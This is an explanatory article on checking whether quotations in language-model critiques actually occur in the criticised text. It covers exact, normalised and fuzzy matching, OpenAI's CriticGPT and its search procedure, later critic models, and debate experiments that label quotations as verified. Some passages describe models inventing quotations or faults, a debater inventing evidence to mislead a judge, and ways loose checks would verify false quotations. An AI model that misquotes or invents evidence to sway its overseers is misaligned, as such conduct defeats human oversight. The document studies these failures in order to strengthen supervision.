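# Checking that quoted spans in language-model critiques actually exist

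## How critiques quote, and how a quotation can fail

Language models can be used to find faults in a text, most often one written by another language model. The resulting critiques commonly quote the passage being criticised and comment on it. The quoted span may not occur in the text, or it may occur but not support the comment. A string search is usually enough to check whether the span occurs. Checking whether it supports the comment takes judgement, from a person or another model.

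### Why raters get critiques

Developers train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters score a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those that scored well. If a rater overlooks a bug in a program, training rewards the bug, and there is more to overlook in harder tasks. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore trained a second model, CriticGPT, to write out what is wrong with an answer. One of their illustrations is a good test case because it is very short and contains a real bug.

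A user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. The answer has two lines:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

`n_lists(3)` returns a list containing the same empty list three times. It looks correct because it prints as `[[], [], []]`, but appending 3 to the first list gives `[[3], [3], [3]]`. The *Sequence Types* page of the Python documentation has a note on this expression, saying it "often haunts new Python programmers", and gives the fix `[[] for i in range(3)]`, which creates a new list each time. In the CriticGPT illustration, the original answer had a correct line of this kind, and a contractor deliberately inserted the bug.

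A sound critique of the function quotes `[[]] * n` and comments that this "creates multiple references to the same list". The quotation shows the rater which eight characters to look at, which is much more useful in a file of several hundred lines than in a two-line function. It also lets software find those characters in the answer and highlight them beside the comment. Finally, it makes the comment specific enough to test. A rater can do little with "there may be a problem with shared data", but can check the same remark about `[[]] * n` in a few seconds by running the code.

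Critics also invent faults, which is why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls them "imperfect supervision aids". A quotation can make an invented fault look better documented than it is.

### Retyping instead of pointing

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) write in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that generative models "have no explicit mechanism to refer to their input". An encoder, another kind of model, can label each piece of a text in place, but a generative model can only write more text. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a bit of punctuation), the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. To quote `[[]] * n`, the model has to produce the brackets, the asterisk and the n again, with the right spaces, and then stop. The output doesn't record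 which line they came from. Asking for the character position instead helps little, because the model has no direct access to the number of characters in each token. Semin and colleagues call the numbers it gives "informed guesses".

Pointer networks, introduced in 2015, chose positions in their input. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) recounts how they fell out of favour once the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, became dominant. The Transformer's attention mechanism can already look up any earlier token, so a separate pointer seemed redundant. But the model still has to produce each token through a layer that scores the whole vocabulary. Godey and Artzi put a pointer back into small research models, but even theirs adds together the probabilities of all positions that hold the same token, so the output doesn't show which position the token came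 from.

How a copy goes wrong depends on how the model finds the next token to copy. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, describe two possible procedures. A model could go by position, fetching the fifth token of the source when it writes the fifth token of the copy. Or it could go by local context, finding a run in the source similar to the last few tokens it wrote and copying whatever follows. They conjecture that models do a mixture of the two. Context matching can fail when the source repeats itself. Suppose the file also held a function ending in `return [[0]] * n`. After writing `return [[`, the model would have two equally good matches and could switch from copying one function to copying the other.

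Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give examples of such slips in *When Copying Is Hard*. In one trace, the model was copying a long random key and wrote `Ipv` for `IPv` in the middle, with everything around it correct. In another, it was copying a laboratory procedure and ended the copy at the first full stop, one sentence too early. A copy can also run on past where it should have ended. Semin and colleagues describe a tendency for models to "fix" text as they copy it, correcting typos, capital letters and even facts. This is a particular problem for critiques, because if a critique objects to a misspelling but quotes the word spelt correctly, the quotation no longer shows the error.

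### Whether the words are there

Here are five bad quotations that a critique of `n_lists` might contain.

| Quoted span | Comment | What is wrong | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[[]]*n` | All the lists are one shared list. | Two spaces are missing. | Existence check, if it demands an exact match |
| `return [0] * n` | This returns zeros, not lists. | Nobody wrote this line. | Existence check, if it is strict enough |
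| `n` | A negative value silently gives an empty list. | The span occurs four times. | Existence check, if it counts the matches |
| `def n_lists(n):` | All the lists are one shared list. | The comment belongs to the next line. | Support check |
| `[[]] * n` | This crashes when n is zero. | The complaint is false. | Support check |

An existence check tests whether a quoted span occurs in the text that the critique attributes it to. The simplest check, exact match, requires every character to agree. A quotation of `[[]]*n` fails if the source spaces the expression differently, although a programmer would read both versions as the same. Coding assistants often meet this problem because many of them edit a file by quoting the old text and supplying the new. OpenCode's edit tool, for example, refuses an edit if the quoted string is not in the file; *AT-AT* (2026) reprints the rule. *CODESTRUCT*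 (2026) lists mismatched whitespace or formatting, and strings that occur more than once, as the typical causes of failed replacements.

A normalised match first removes differences that its designer considers harmless, such as case or spacing, from both texts. Deciding what is harmless takes care. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine ways of matching in turn, starting with exact match. One of them collapses every run of whitespace into a single space, which handles a copy with doubled spaces but doesn't help with `[[]]*n`, where there is no space to collapse. Deleting all whitespace would work, but indentation changes what a Python program does, and a quotation of a wrongly indented line would then also match a correctly indented one. In legal writing, "[W]here" marks a capital that the writer has changed, and the checking instructions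 in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) leave that word out of the string search.

A fuzzy match is looser still, accepting any span whose similarity to some passage exceeds a threshold. The same nine-step tool uses SequenceMatcher, a class in Python's standard library for comparing sequences, for part of its work. Its `ratio()` method doubles the number of characters that match in order and divides by the combined length of the two strings. For `[[]]*n` against `[[]] * n` that gives 12/14, or about 0.86. For the invented `return [0] * n` against the real `return [[]] * n` it gives 26/29, or about 0.90. Any threshold low enough to accept the harmless miscopy therefore also accepts the invented line. This is partly because two lost spaces lower the score more in a short span. The larger problem is that the score doesn't reflect what the characters mean.

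An unmatched span is any quoted span that fails the check, whatever the cause. The check alone cannot distinguish a careless copy from an invention, so the number of unmatched spans does not measure how many quotations were fabricated.

The span `n` has the opposite problem of matching too easily. It occurs as the first letter of the function's name, as the parameter, as the last letter of `return`, and as the multiplier at the end. The comment attached to it is true, because Python treats a negative multiplier as zero, but a search that stops at the first match will highlight the function's name. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) describes a code-editing set-up that falls back on the first match, and flags this as a guess that can silently change the wrong instance. OpenCode's tool rejects an ambiguous string and requires more of the surrounding text. Rejection looks like the better rule for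 critiques, since quoting `* n` would have identified the multiplier. The model could instead state which occurrence it means, but that relies on its ability to count, which Semin and colleagues consider unreliable.

### Whether the words bear out the comment

A support check tests whether a quoted span, once found, supports the claim attached to it. Suppose a critique quotes `def n_lists(n):` with the comment about the shared list. The line is real and the comment is true of the function, but a rater who looks at the highlighted line will find nothing wrong with it. If the critique instead quotes `[[]] * n` with the complaint about zero, it quotes the right line but makes a false claim about it, since `n_lists(0)` returns an empty list without crashing. Both are misattached quotations, which are real quotations that come from the wrong place or do not support the claim, so a string search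 cannot catch them.

The existence check also misses a quotation that stops too early or runs too long, provided all of the quoted text is in the source. For example, `[[]]` occurs in the function, so it passes the check. But `[[]]` is harmless by itself, and the sharing comes from the `* n` that the quotation left off.

A person can do the support check. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a critique contained at least one "fake problem". That rating concerns only whether the comments are true, so a true comment attached to the wrong line might well pass. A checker can also be too strict. The contractor's comment on `[[]] * n` also warns that editing any element changes all the lists, which is true of appending to an element but not of replacing it with a new list. A very literal checker could mark down that comment even though a working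 programmer would find it useful.

Some complaints remain open after both checks. In the CriticGPT illustration, a critique quotes `def n_lists(n):` and objects that the name is not very descriptive. The line exists and contains the name, but whether the name is poor is a matter of taste. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of false claims in reviews of scientific papers, counts a review's claim as hallucinated when the paper does not support it or shows it to be incorrect. Its definition excludes tone and opinion.

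A critique that contained only the remark about the name would also have missed the bug, and a quotation check would not have revealed this. If the complaint is that the function has no documentation, there is also no passage to quote. A model that must quote something may pick `def n_lists(n):`, and the support check then has to cover the whole function, because one line can't show that the rest lacks documentation.

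### Copying from the input and citing from memory

The model has the `n_lists` function in its input while it writes. This is normally true of a critic, which receives the answer it is criticizing. A model that supplies a reference or a legal precedent without a document in its input has to rely on what it learned in training. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) studies this "closed-book" setting.

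Language models probably invent more when they quote or cite from memory than when the source is in context. Training to predict the next token favours fluent, plausible text over accurate text, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a fundamental cause of hallucination. Later training on human feedback can make it worse by penalising "I don't know". A citation with a plausible author, title and year satisfies that kind of training whether or not the paper exists. When the source is in context, the most likely continuation of a half-finished quotation is usually the true one, because the model can copy it from the source.

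The difference need not always hold. A model may perfectly recall a sentence that appears thousands of times in its training data. Memory can also interfere with copying. The usual way to write this function is `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, so a model copying the faulty line may produce the usual one instead.

The two settings also differ in what a check can establish. When the text is in context, there is one known text to search, and if an exact search finds nothing, the string is not there. When a model cites from memory, the source itself may not exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* puts that question first for legal citations, because if a case is invented, its quotations and supposed holding need no separate check. Zhao and colleagues looked up references in two bibliographic databases and still needed a category for unresolved ones, since a missing record does not prove that a paper does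 not exist. The failure rate for citations from memory therefore depends partly on what the databases cover. For quotations of text in context, the rate depends on how strictly quotations must match the text, and it may include many that fail only because of missing spaces.

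## CriticGPT: comments attached to quoted code

CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI built in 2024. It is now several generations old, but OpenAI published the whole procedure, including a search that makes the model start one quotation after another.

### A highlight, then a comment

CriticGPT takes a question and an answer as input. McAleese and colleagues took most of the questions and answers from data that OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. They kept responses in which at least half of the lines were Python, extracted the largest block of code as the answer, and discarded the rest. The answers in the training set were short, averaging 300 to 400 tokens.

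Each critique is plain text in a fixed pattern. The critic opens a Markdown code block with three backticks, copies the code it objects to, closes the block and writes a comment. McAleese and colleagues call the copied code a highlight, and most critiques contain several. All the models in the study got the same prompt, including the ordinary ChatGPT model used as a baseline. The researchers adjusted the prompt by hand to make ChatGPT follow the format as often as possible.

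OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the model, has an example. A user wants a function that opens files, but only files inside a directory called `/safedir`. The answer turns the requested path into an absolute path and then runs this test:

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

CriticGPT highlights the line and warns that a user could get past it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) or a similarly named directory. Both warnings are correct. A file in `/safedir_old` passes the test because its path starts with `/safedir`. The critic then recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths directory by directory. This would block `/safedir_old` but not the symbolic link, because the function uses only the text of the paths. An existence check would confirm that the highlighted line is real but would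 not reveal that the advice is incomplete.

### Training on inserted bugs

Most of the training data came from a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors tested them on a critic. Their instructions were to insert bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, although nobody strictly enforced this.

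The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. Someone who has just planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique identifies it, and contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to refer to. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and its scores guided the critic's reinforcement learning.

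The rating form had six questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7:

- whether the critique pointed out the known bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was compared with the other critiques

Contractors also explained their ratings in writing. The form had no question about whether the highlighted code occurs in the answer. McAleese and colleagues use "hallucinations" and "hallucinated bugs" to mean the fake problems covered by the fourth question. A hallucinated quotation is a different failure, and either can happen without the other.

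One of McAleese and colleagues' sample critiques contains a hallucinated bug attached to real code. The program encrypts and decrypts messages. One comment, beneath the line `from Crypto.Cipher import AES`, says that the import doesn't use the library's preferred namespace. Another says that the program discards the authentication tag, which would show whether anyone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment is a hallucinated bug but don't identify it. It is presumably the import comment, because the program does discard the tag and never verifies it when decrypting. Both lines of code exist, so an existence check would accept both.

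The reverse is also possible. Suppose the critic had quoted `c = cipher.encrypt(m)`, which is not in the program, and commented that nothing checks the message for tampering. The quotation would be an unmatched span, but the problem would be real, so a contractor who took the form literally would report no fake problem.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs each time the trained critic writes a critique. It makes the model open highlights and uses the reward model to choose among the results.

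1. The software starts the critique with three backticks and samples four continuations from the model.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software deletes the end marker from each of the two, along with the last paragraph if that paragraph contains no highlight. It appends three backticks again and samples four continuations of each critique, which makes eight.
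4. The software keeps the best two of the eight and repeats the process, for four rounds of sampling in all.
5. From the critiques of all four rounds, the software picks the one with the highest final score.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. With n = 4 continuations, k = 2 survivors and d = 4 rounds, the paper's formula gives the same total, n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

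The deletion in step 3 makes sense because CriticGPT tends to end with a conclusion. Several sample critiques close with a general remark that the programmer needs to fix these issues. If that paragraph stayed in, the next highlight would come after it.

The final score in step 5 is the reward model's score plus a bonus for each highlight:

final score = reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

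Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, while another has four highlights and a reward score of 0.7. With a length modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. With a modifier of 0.2, the longer one scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. Critiques from every round are compared, so a short one from the first round can still be selected.

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, at which the trained critic averaged two, three, four and five highlights. They usually use the name CriticGPT for the version that averages four highlights. Ordinary ChatGPT averaged up to seven under the same procedure. The procedure has only four rounds, so many of ChatGPT's continuations must have contained more than one highlight.

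### What an opened highlight guarantees

As described, the search does not rule out invented quotations, though two phrases in the paper could suggest that it does. McAleese and colleagues call the method "constrained sampling" and describe the first step as "forcing the model to select part of the answer", but they explain that in practice this is "just appending the string" of three backticks. The model then still chooses from its whole vocabulary, so it can copy the `startswith` line correctly, miscopy it, or invent a line. Some other systems restrict decoding to text that occurs in the source, but nothing in this description suggests that CriticGPT did.

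The description does not include a step after sampling to check that the highlighted text exists either. Step 3 depends on whether a paragraph contains a highlight, and step 5 on the number of highlights, but neither compares a highlight with the answer. As described, an invented highlight would earn the same bonus as a genuine one.

Most highlights were probably genuine, because the answer was short and in the model's input, and a line of code is easy to copy. Contractors would also tend to mark down a critique if they could not find the code it quoted, and the reward model may have learned to score such critiques lower. These are reasons to expect a low rate of unmatched spans, but McAleese and colleagues do not report that rate, and their hallucination figures are not a substitute for it.

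The search might also have made some things worse, because step 3 makes the model open another highlight after it has finished a critique, even if it has no further faults to report. The easiest way to continue is probably to quote a real line and complain about something trivial. If so, step 3 would mostly add nitpicks and fake problems, and an existence check would catch few of them because the quoted lines are real.

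### Preferences, false alarms and deleted comments

On code with naturally occurring bugs, which earlier raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers, contractors compared critiques from different sources without knowing which was which. They preferred the critiques from CriticGPT to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Two other comparisons gave similar results:

| Comparison | Preference for the first | 69% confidence interval |
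|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but still exclude 50%. CriticGPT's critiques were preferred over human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, which resemble its training data more closely.

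The contractors who wrote the human critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each critique. In the training data for tampered code, their critiques averaged 126 tokens, while model critiques averaged 310. McAleese and colleagues consider this shorter length the main reason the contractors did worse, ahead of gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

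A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a spurious complaint. Models hallucinated bugs and nitpicked much more often than humans did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Raising the length modifier tends to make critiques more comprehensive but adds false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate set of human ratings for each setting, which was too expensive. The ratings of fake problems are also fairly noisy, since contractors agreed less about them than about whether a critique had caught the known bug.

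When contractors worked with CriticGPT, the form they opened already contained its comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided humans and contained fewer hallucinated bugs than those of CriticGPT alone. In effect, the contractors were doing a support check by hand. The published counts don't include the reasons for their choices, so it is impossible to tell whether they deleted any comment because its quotation was wrong.

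CriticGPT also found faults outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran a version without the search on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

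The clearest negative result came from competition programming. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard problem without running the code, and critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly. OpenAI also acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem, and that the work focuses on errors a critic can point out in one place. A bug that arises from several distant lines is harder to highlight, even if the critic copies each line accurately.

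### Quotations in earlier critics

CriticGPT follows an earlier OpenAI project in which critiques did not have to quote anything. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a passage. A critique might read "The last sentence is irrelevant", and the rater would then have to find that sentence. Raters who saw such critiques still found about 50% more faults than raters who saw none.

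Some of these critiques quoted the summary anyway, and the randomly chosen samples include both good and bad quotations. One summary has "principals" where it should have "principles". All five critiques of it quote the wrong word accurately, so an existence check would accept them all. Three give the right correction, and a human rater marked those as helpful. The other two suggest adding an "l" or an "a", which makes no sense.

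Another summary describes a message from the White House as "tone deaf". One critique corrects "tone dead" to "tone-deaf", but "tone dead" does not appear in the summary, and the rater marked the critique as unhelpful. A different critique of the same summary, which the rater found helpful, quotes "triumph over darkness" where the summary has "triumph over the darkness". An exact match against the summary would reject both quotes, although the second may come from the original article.

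Saunders and colleagues also collected quotations from people. In one variant of the task, raters who reported an inaccurate or incoherent statement had to highlight it in the summary, and raters who reported an omission had to highlight the missing material in the original passage. Raters could therefore support even a complaint about an omission with a quotation, but only because a summary has a source text, which a Python function usually doesn't. The training data included 14,234 tasks of finding quotations for critiques, separate from the task of writing the critiques.

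They then tested whether quotations help raters. They retrained the model to support its critiques with quotations from the summary or the passage. When a rater clicked on a critique, the interface highlighted its quotations, and buttons let the rater jump to them. Raters found no more faults than before, but they saved a little under a minute. Unassisted raters in another experiment took a little over six minutes per task.

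A much simpler method saved almost as much time. The software highlighted the longest runs of characters that the critique and the text had in common. For a critique that mentions "principals", this would highlight "principals" in the summary. Such a highlight always matches the text, because the software takes it from there, but it may mark the wrong passage. The result suggests that quotations helped mostly by showing raters where to look, at least in texts they can read in a few minutes. The saving could be larger with a long program, but Saunders and colleagues did not test that.

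*INSTRUCTSCORE* (2023), published a year before CriticGPT, describes a model that explains errors in generated text. For each error, the model gives a type, a location, a severity and an explanation. An explicit check then establishes whether the span given as the location is in the sentence under review. The paper's list of possible failures distinguishes existence from support, with separate entries for a location that is not in the text, a location that does not fit the explanation, and a wrong explanation of a real error.

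### Critics of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating work. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described that research as designed for simpler tasks and not suitable for deployment in practice. Their newer reviewer, part of OpenAI's Codex coding system, can search a whole repository and run code. It also accepts that it will miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

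P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A quotation mostly affects the second term. If it doesn't match the code, it raises that term because the developer looks for a line that isn't there. Trębacz and colleagues measured how often comments were incorrect and found that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. They don't report how often quotations matched the code.

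Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a judge that compares two chatbot answers. Its prompt provides one pair of tags for direct quotations and another for paraphrases, so a passage between quotation tags is supposed to be an exact copy. The reinforcement learning does not check whether it is. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it picks the answer that the data marks as better and −1 otherwise, regardless of whether its quotations are real.

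Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) do publish a match rate in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. Their critics look for errors in long solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and the critiques then help to train the model that wrote the solutions. The prompt asks for up to five errors, each with a quotation of at most ten words, copied "character for character", and a short sentence about what is wrong. The prompt also includes a correct reference solution, placed after the faulty one to discourage the critic from quoting the reference instead.

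The table gives results for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The three figures in each cell are for logic puzzles, easier mathematics and harder mathematics.

| Critic | Quotations found verbatim (%) | Solutions with a quotation near a known error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 98, 96, 95 | 57, 62, 67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96, 82, 83 | 26, 22, 27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, criticising itself | 77, 64, 68 | 20, 18, 21 |

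A quotation counts as "near" if it is within five sentences of an error that one model had flagged and another had confirmed, in solutions of roughly 500 sentences. Only one quotation out of a possible five had to be near. Even so, Qwen3-8B came near a known error in only 26% of the logic solutions, although 96% of its quotations were genuine. Nearness doesn't fully test whether a quotation supports the critique, because a distant quotation might identify an error that the other models overlooked, and a nearby one might come with a false explanation. But the gap is so large that a high match rate clearly can't be taken as a sign of a good critique.

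The match rate also depends on the text and on the software that reads the critique. For solutions by two Olmo-3 models, which were two to three times as long, gpt-5.2's rate ranged from 86% to 97%. Qwen3-1.7B's rates for critiques of its own solutions dropped from 77%, 64% and 68% to 33%, 42% and 45% when Maniparambil and colleagues applied the format rules strictly. Many of the remaining failures were paraphrases. These figures are therefore a loose guide at best to CriticGPT, which was an older model and quoted code.

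Whether the check finds a quotation can depend on which text it searches. When asked for errors in a mathematics solution, Qwen3-1.7B also quoted the statement that "the student's final answer is known to be WRONG", which comes from the critic's own instructions. The check would have found this quotation if it searched the model's whole input, but not if it searched only the solution. In a critique of a logic puzzle, the same model listed five supposed errors, such as "Noah is a knave", but commented that each was correct.

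Critiques with imperfect quotations were still useful for training. In a further experiment, the training method applied its correction to the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it, so it depended on locating the quotation correctly. When gpt-5-mini wrote the critiques, 96% of quotations matched, and the trained model's accuracy on puzzles larger than those it had trained on rose from 0.567 to 0.606. When the model criticised itself, 82% matched and accuracy rose to 0.593, about two thirds of that gain. Unmatched quotations may explain some of the difference, but the self-critic was also weaker at finding errors, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

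## Debate experiments: labelling quotations as verified or unverified

In debate experiments, software checks the debaters' quotations and shows the results to the judge. Debate is a proposed method for supervising a model with more knowledge than its supervisor. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks one. Each debater can improve its chance of winning by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find every mistake without help.

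### A judge who cannot read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had rated the best distractor. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, the answers and the debate transcript. Quotations were therefore the judge's only direct access to the story.

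The debaters were usually two copies of the same model. In each of three rounds, both wrote an argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's argument for that round. For comparison, Khan and colleagues also ran "consultancies", in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to a judge's questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and got 300 words per round to make up for the missing opponent.

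A rater who reads a critique can normally also read the text. Hiding the text from the judge makes debate a less realistic stand-in for critiques, but it shows how much a judge depends on quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

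### The rule and the labels

Debaters had to put quotations between special tags. The software then handled each tagged quotation in three steps.

1. It converted the quotation and the story to lower case and stripped the punctuation from both.
2. It searched the story for the resulting string.
3. It replaced the tags with new ones that marked the quotation as verified if the search succeeded, and as unverified if it failed.

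This is a normalised match. Passages in ordinary quotation marks, without tags, did not go through the check.

Khan and colleagues told the debaters how the labels worked, that verified quotations were crucial, and that the judge would deduct points for unverified ones. Debaters would also earn points for showing that an opponent's quotation was misleading. Labels from earlier rounds stayed in the transcript, so a debater could see which of the opponent's quotations had been labelled unverified.

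The instructions to model judges described verified quotations as direct string matches. The check is slightly less strict than that, because it also accepts quotations with different punctuation. The judges were told not to trust unverified quotations or anything in ordinary quotation marks. Human judges saw verified quotations highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow.

The labels also affected which arguments reached the judge. In the main experiments, the software sampled 16 versions of each argument and labelled their quotations. GPT-4-Turbo then scored how persuasive each version was, and the software kept the best. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo could not see the story and had the same warning about unverified quotations, so an argument with an unverified quotation was probably less likely to be selected. CriticGPT's search, as described, had no comparable step.

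Khan and colleagues also counted how often debaters invented quotations. They treated a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and shared no short run of words with the story, which excludes most quotations that were just copied carelessly. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer fakes than the Claude models or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Selecting the best of several arguments increased the average number of verified quotations for all the base models. These models are all old now, and the figures after selection don't show how often a model misquotes when nobody is checking.

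Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, adapted the system for a wider range of tasks. They describe their check as a substring search and don't mention any changes to case or punctuation. They asked models for "passages" instead of "quotes", because models asked for quotes often picked out a character's speech and failed to extract anything from articles without characters. Their judges got the same warning not to trust unverified passages, but by default had to answer immediately. Khan and colleagues had asked their judges to consider first whether the verified quotations made each debater trustworthy.

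### What this normalisation would do to code

Stripping punctuation from a story mostly removes harmless differences, such as a curly quotation mark copied as a straight one. But in code, punctuation carries much of the meaning. For example, if the software strips every character in Python's standard list of punctuation, which includes brackets and asterisks, the expression `[[]] * n` shrinks to an `n` with some spaces before it. A search for it could then succeed almost anywhere the letter n occurs.

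The same rule would verify all of these false quotations:

| Code in the source | False quotation | What both become, ignoring extra spaces |
|---|---|---|
| `x = y` | `x == y` | `x y` |
| `a < b` | `a > b` | `a b` |
| `items[-1]` | `items[1]` | `items1` |
| `return [[]] * n` | `return [{}] * n` | `return n` |
| `Count` | `count` | `count` |

In the first pair, one expression stores a value and the other compares two values. Mixing them up is a common bug and a likely subject for a critique. In the third pair, `items[-1]` is the last item in a list and `items[1]` is the second. A critic could quote the wrong one, complain about it, and still have the quotation labelled as verified.

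A better normalisation for code would split both texts into Python tokens, such as names, numbers, brackets and operators, and compare those. `[[]]*n` would then match `[[]] * n`, but `x = y` would not match `x == y`.

Prose has similar problems, though fewer. With punctuation removed, "You killed him?" matches "You killed him." and "we're" matches "were". A dose of 1.5 mg becomes 15 mg, which hardly matters in a science-fiction story but would be dangerous to overlook in a medical record. The right normalisation therefore depends on the kind of text.

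### Accuracy with and without debate

With two possible answers, a judge who guesses is right half the time. Khan and colleagues report these accuracies, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and consultants:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The human figures come from different sets of questions. Judges answered 47 questions with the help of debates or consultancies and a separate 24 without help. The 89% comes from the dataset's original testers, and Khan and colleagues expect that people with the story would do somewhat better on the questions they selected, which exclude ambiguous ones. Even so, debate brought human judges close to the accuracy of people who had read the story.

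*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the first debate experiments on QuALITY, with human debaters and only one or two turns, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the first clear success, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations. The interface highlighted these in yellow so that the judge knew they were verbatim. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

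When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, so having an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 used evidence poorly, quoting less than half as much new material per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Khan and colleagues later told their debaters that repeating a quotation brought no advantage.

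Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and four models, rather than humans, as judges. On three tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than when answering without the article. Judges did better still when they could read the article. Other tasks, in subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no article to check quotations against. On those tasks, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse judging debates than answering directly.

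### How much of the gain comes from checked quotations

Consultants had the quotation check too, so the rise from 78% to 88% for human judges can't come from the check alone. It most likely comes from having an opponent. For model judges, a lone consultant with verified quotations raised accuracy only from 48% to 54%. Michael and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Their human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and their debaters 3.5%, but judges were less accurate after listening to consultants.

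To test the value of quotations more directly, Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo experts use only quotations, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo also acting as the judge. In both debates and consultancies, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. They explain that lying is easier without quotations, and that any free text helps the expert with the wrong answer. They kept both quotations and arguments in the main experiments because that is more natural for people to read.

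Kenton and colleagues conclude from this test that checked quotations contributed more to judges' accuracy on QuALITY than argument did. They consider this a weakness of the dataset as a test of debate, since a supervisor of much more capable models may have no way to check quotations. This matters less for critiques, because the criticized text can usually be searched.

However, the test does not separate the effect of quoting from the effect of checking, because debaters in the arguments-only version had no quotations at all, rather than unchecked ones. Khan and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where they changed the labels in finished debates on 150 questions, for example by marking one debater's verified quotations as unverified while leaving the words alone. With their early instructions, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, so the model was not using the labels. With stricter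 instructions, which explained the labels more fully and repeated the warning, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the right side's were.

A label helps a model judge only if the instructions make the judge rely on it, and a judge that relies on labels will also be misled by a mistaken one. A check so strict that it rejects a genuine quotation over a comma can therefore push the judge towards the wrong answer. That is a good reason to normalise the story text generously, even at the risk of accepting an occasional misquotation.

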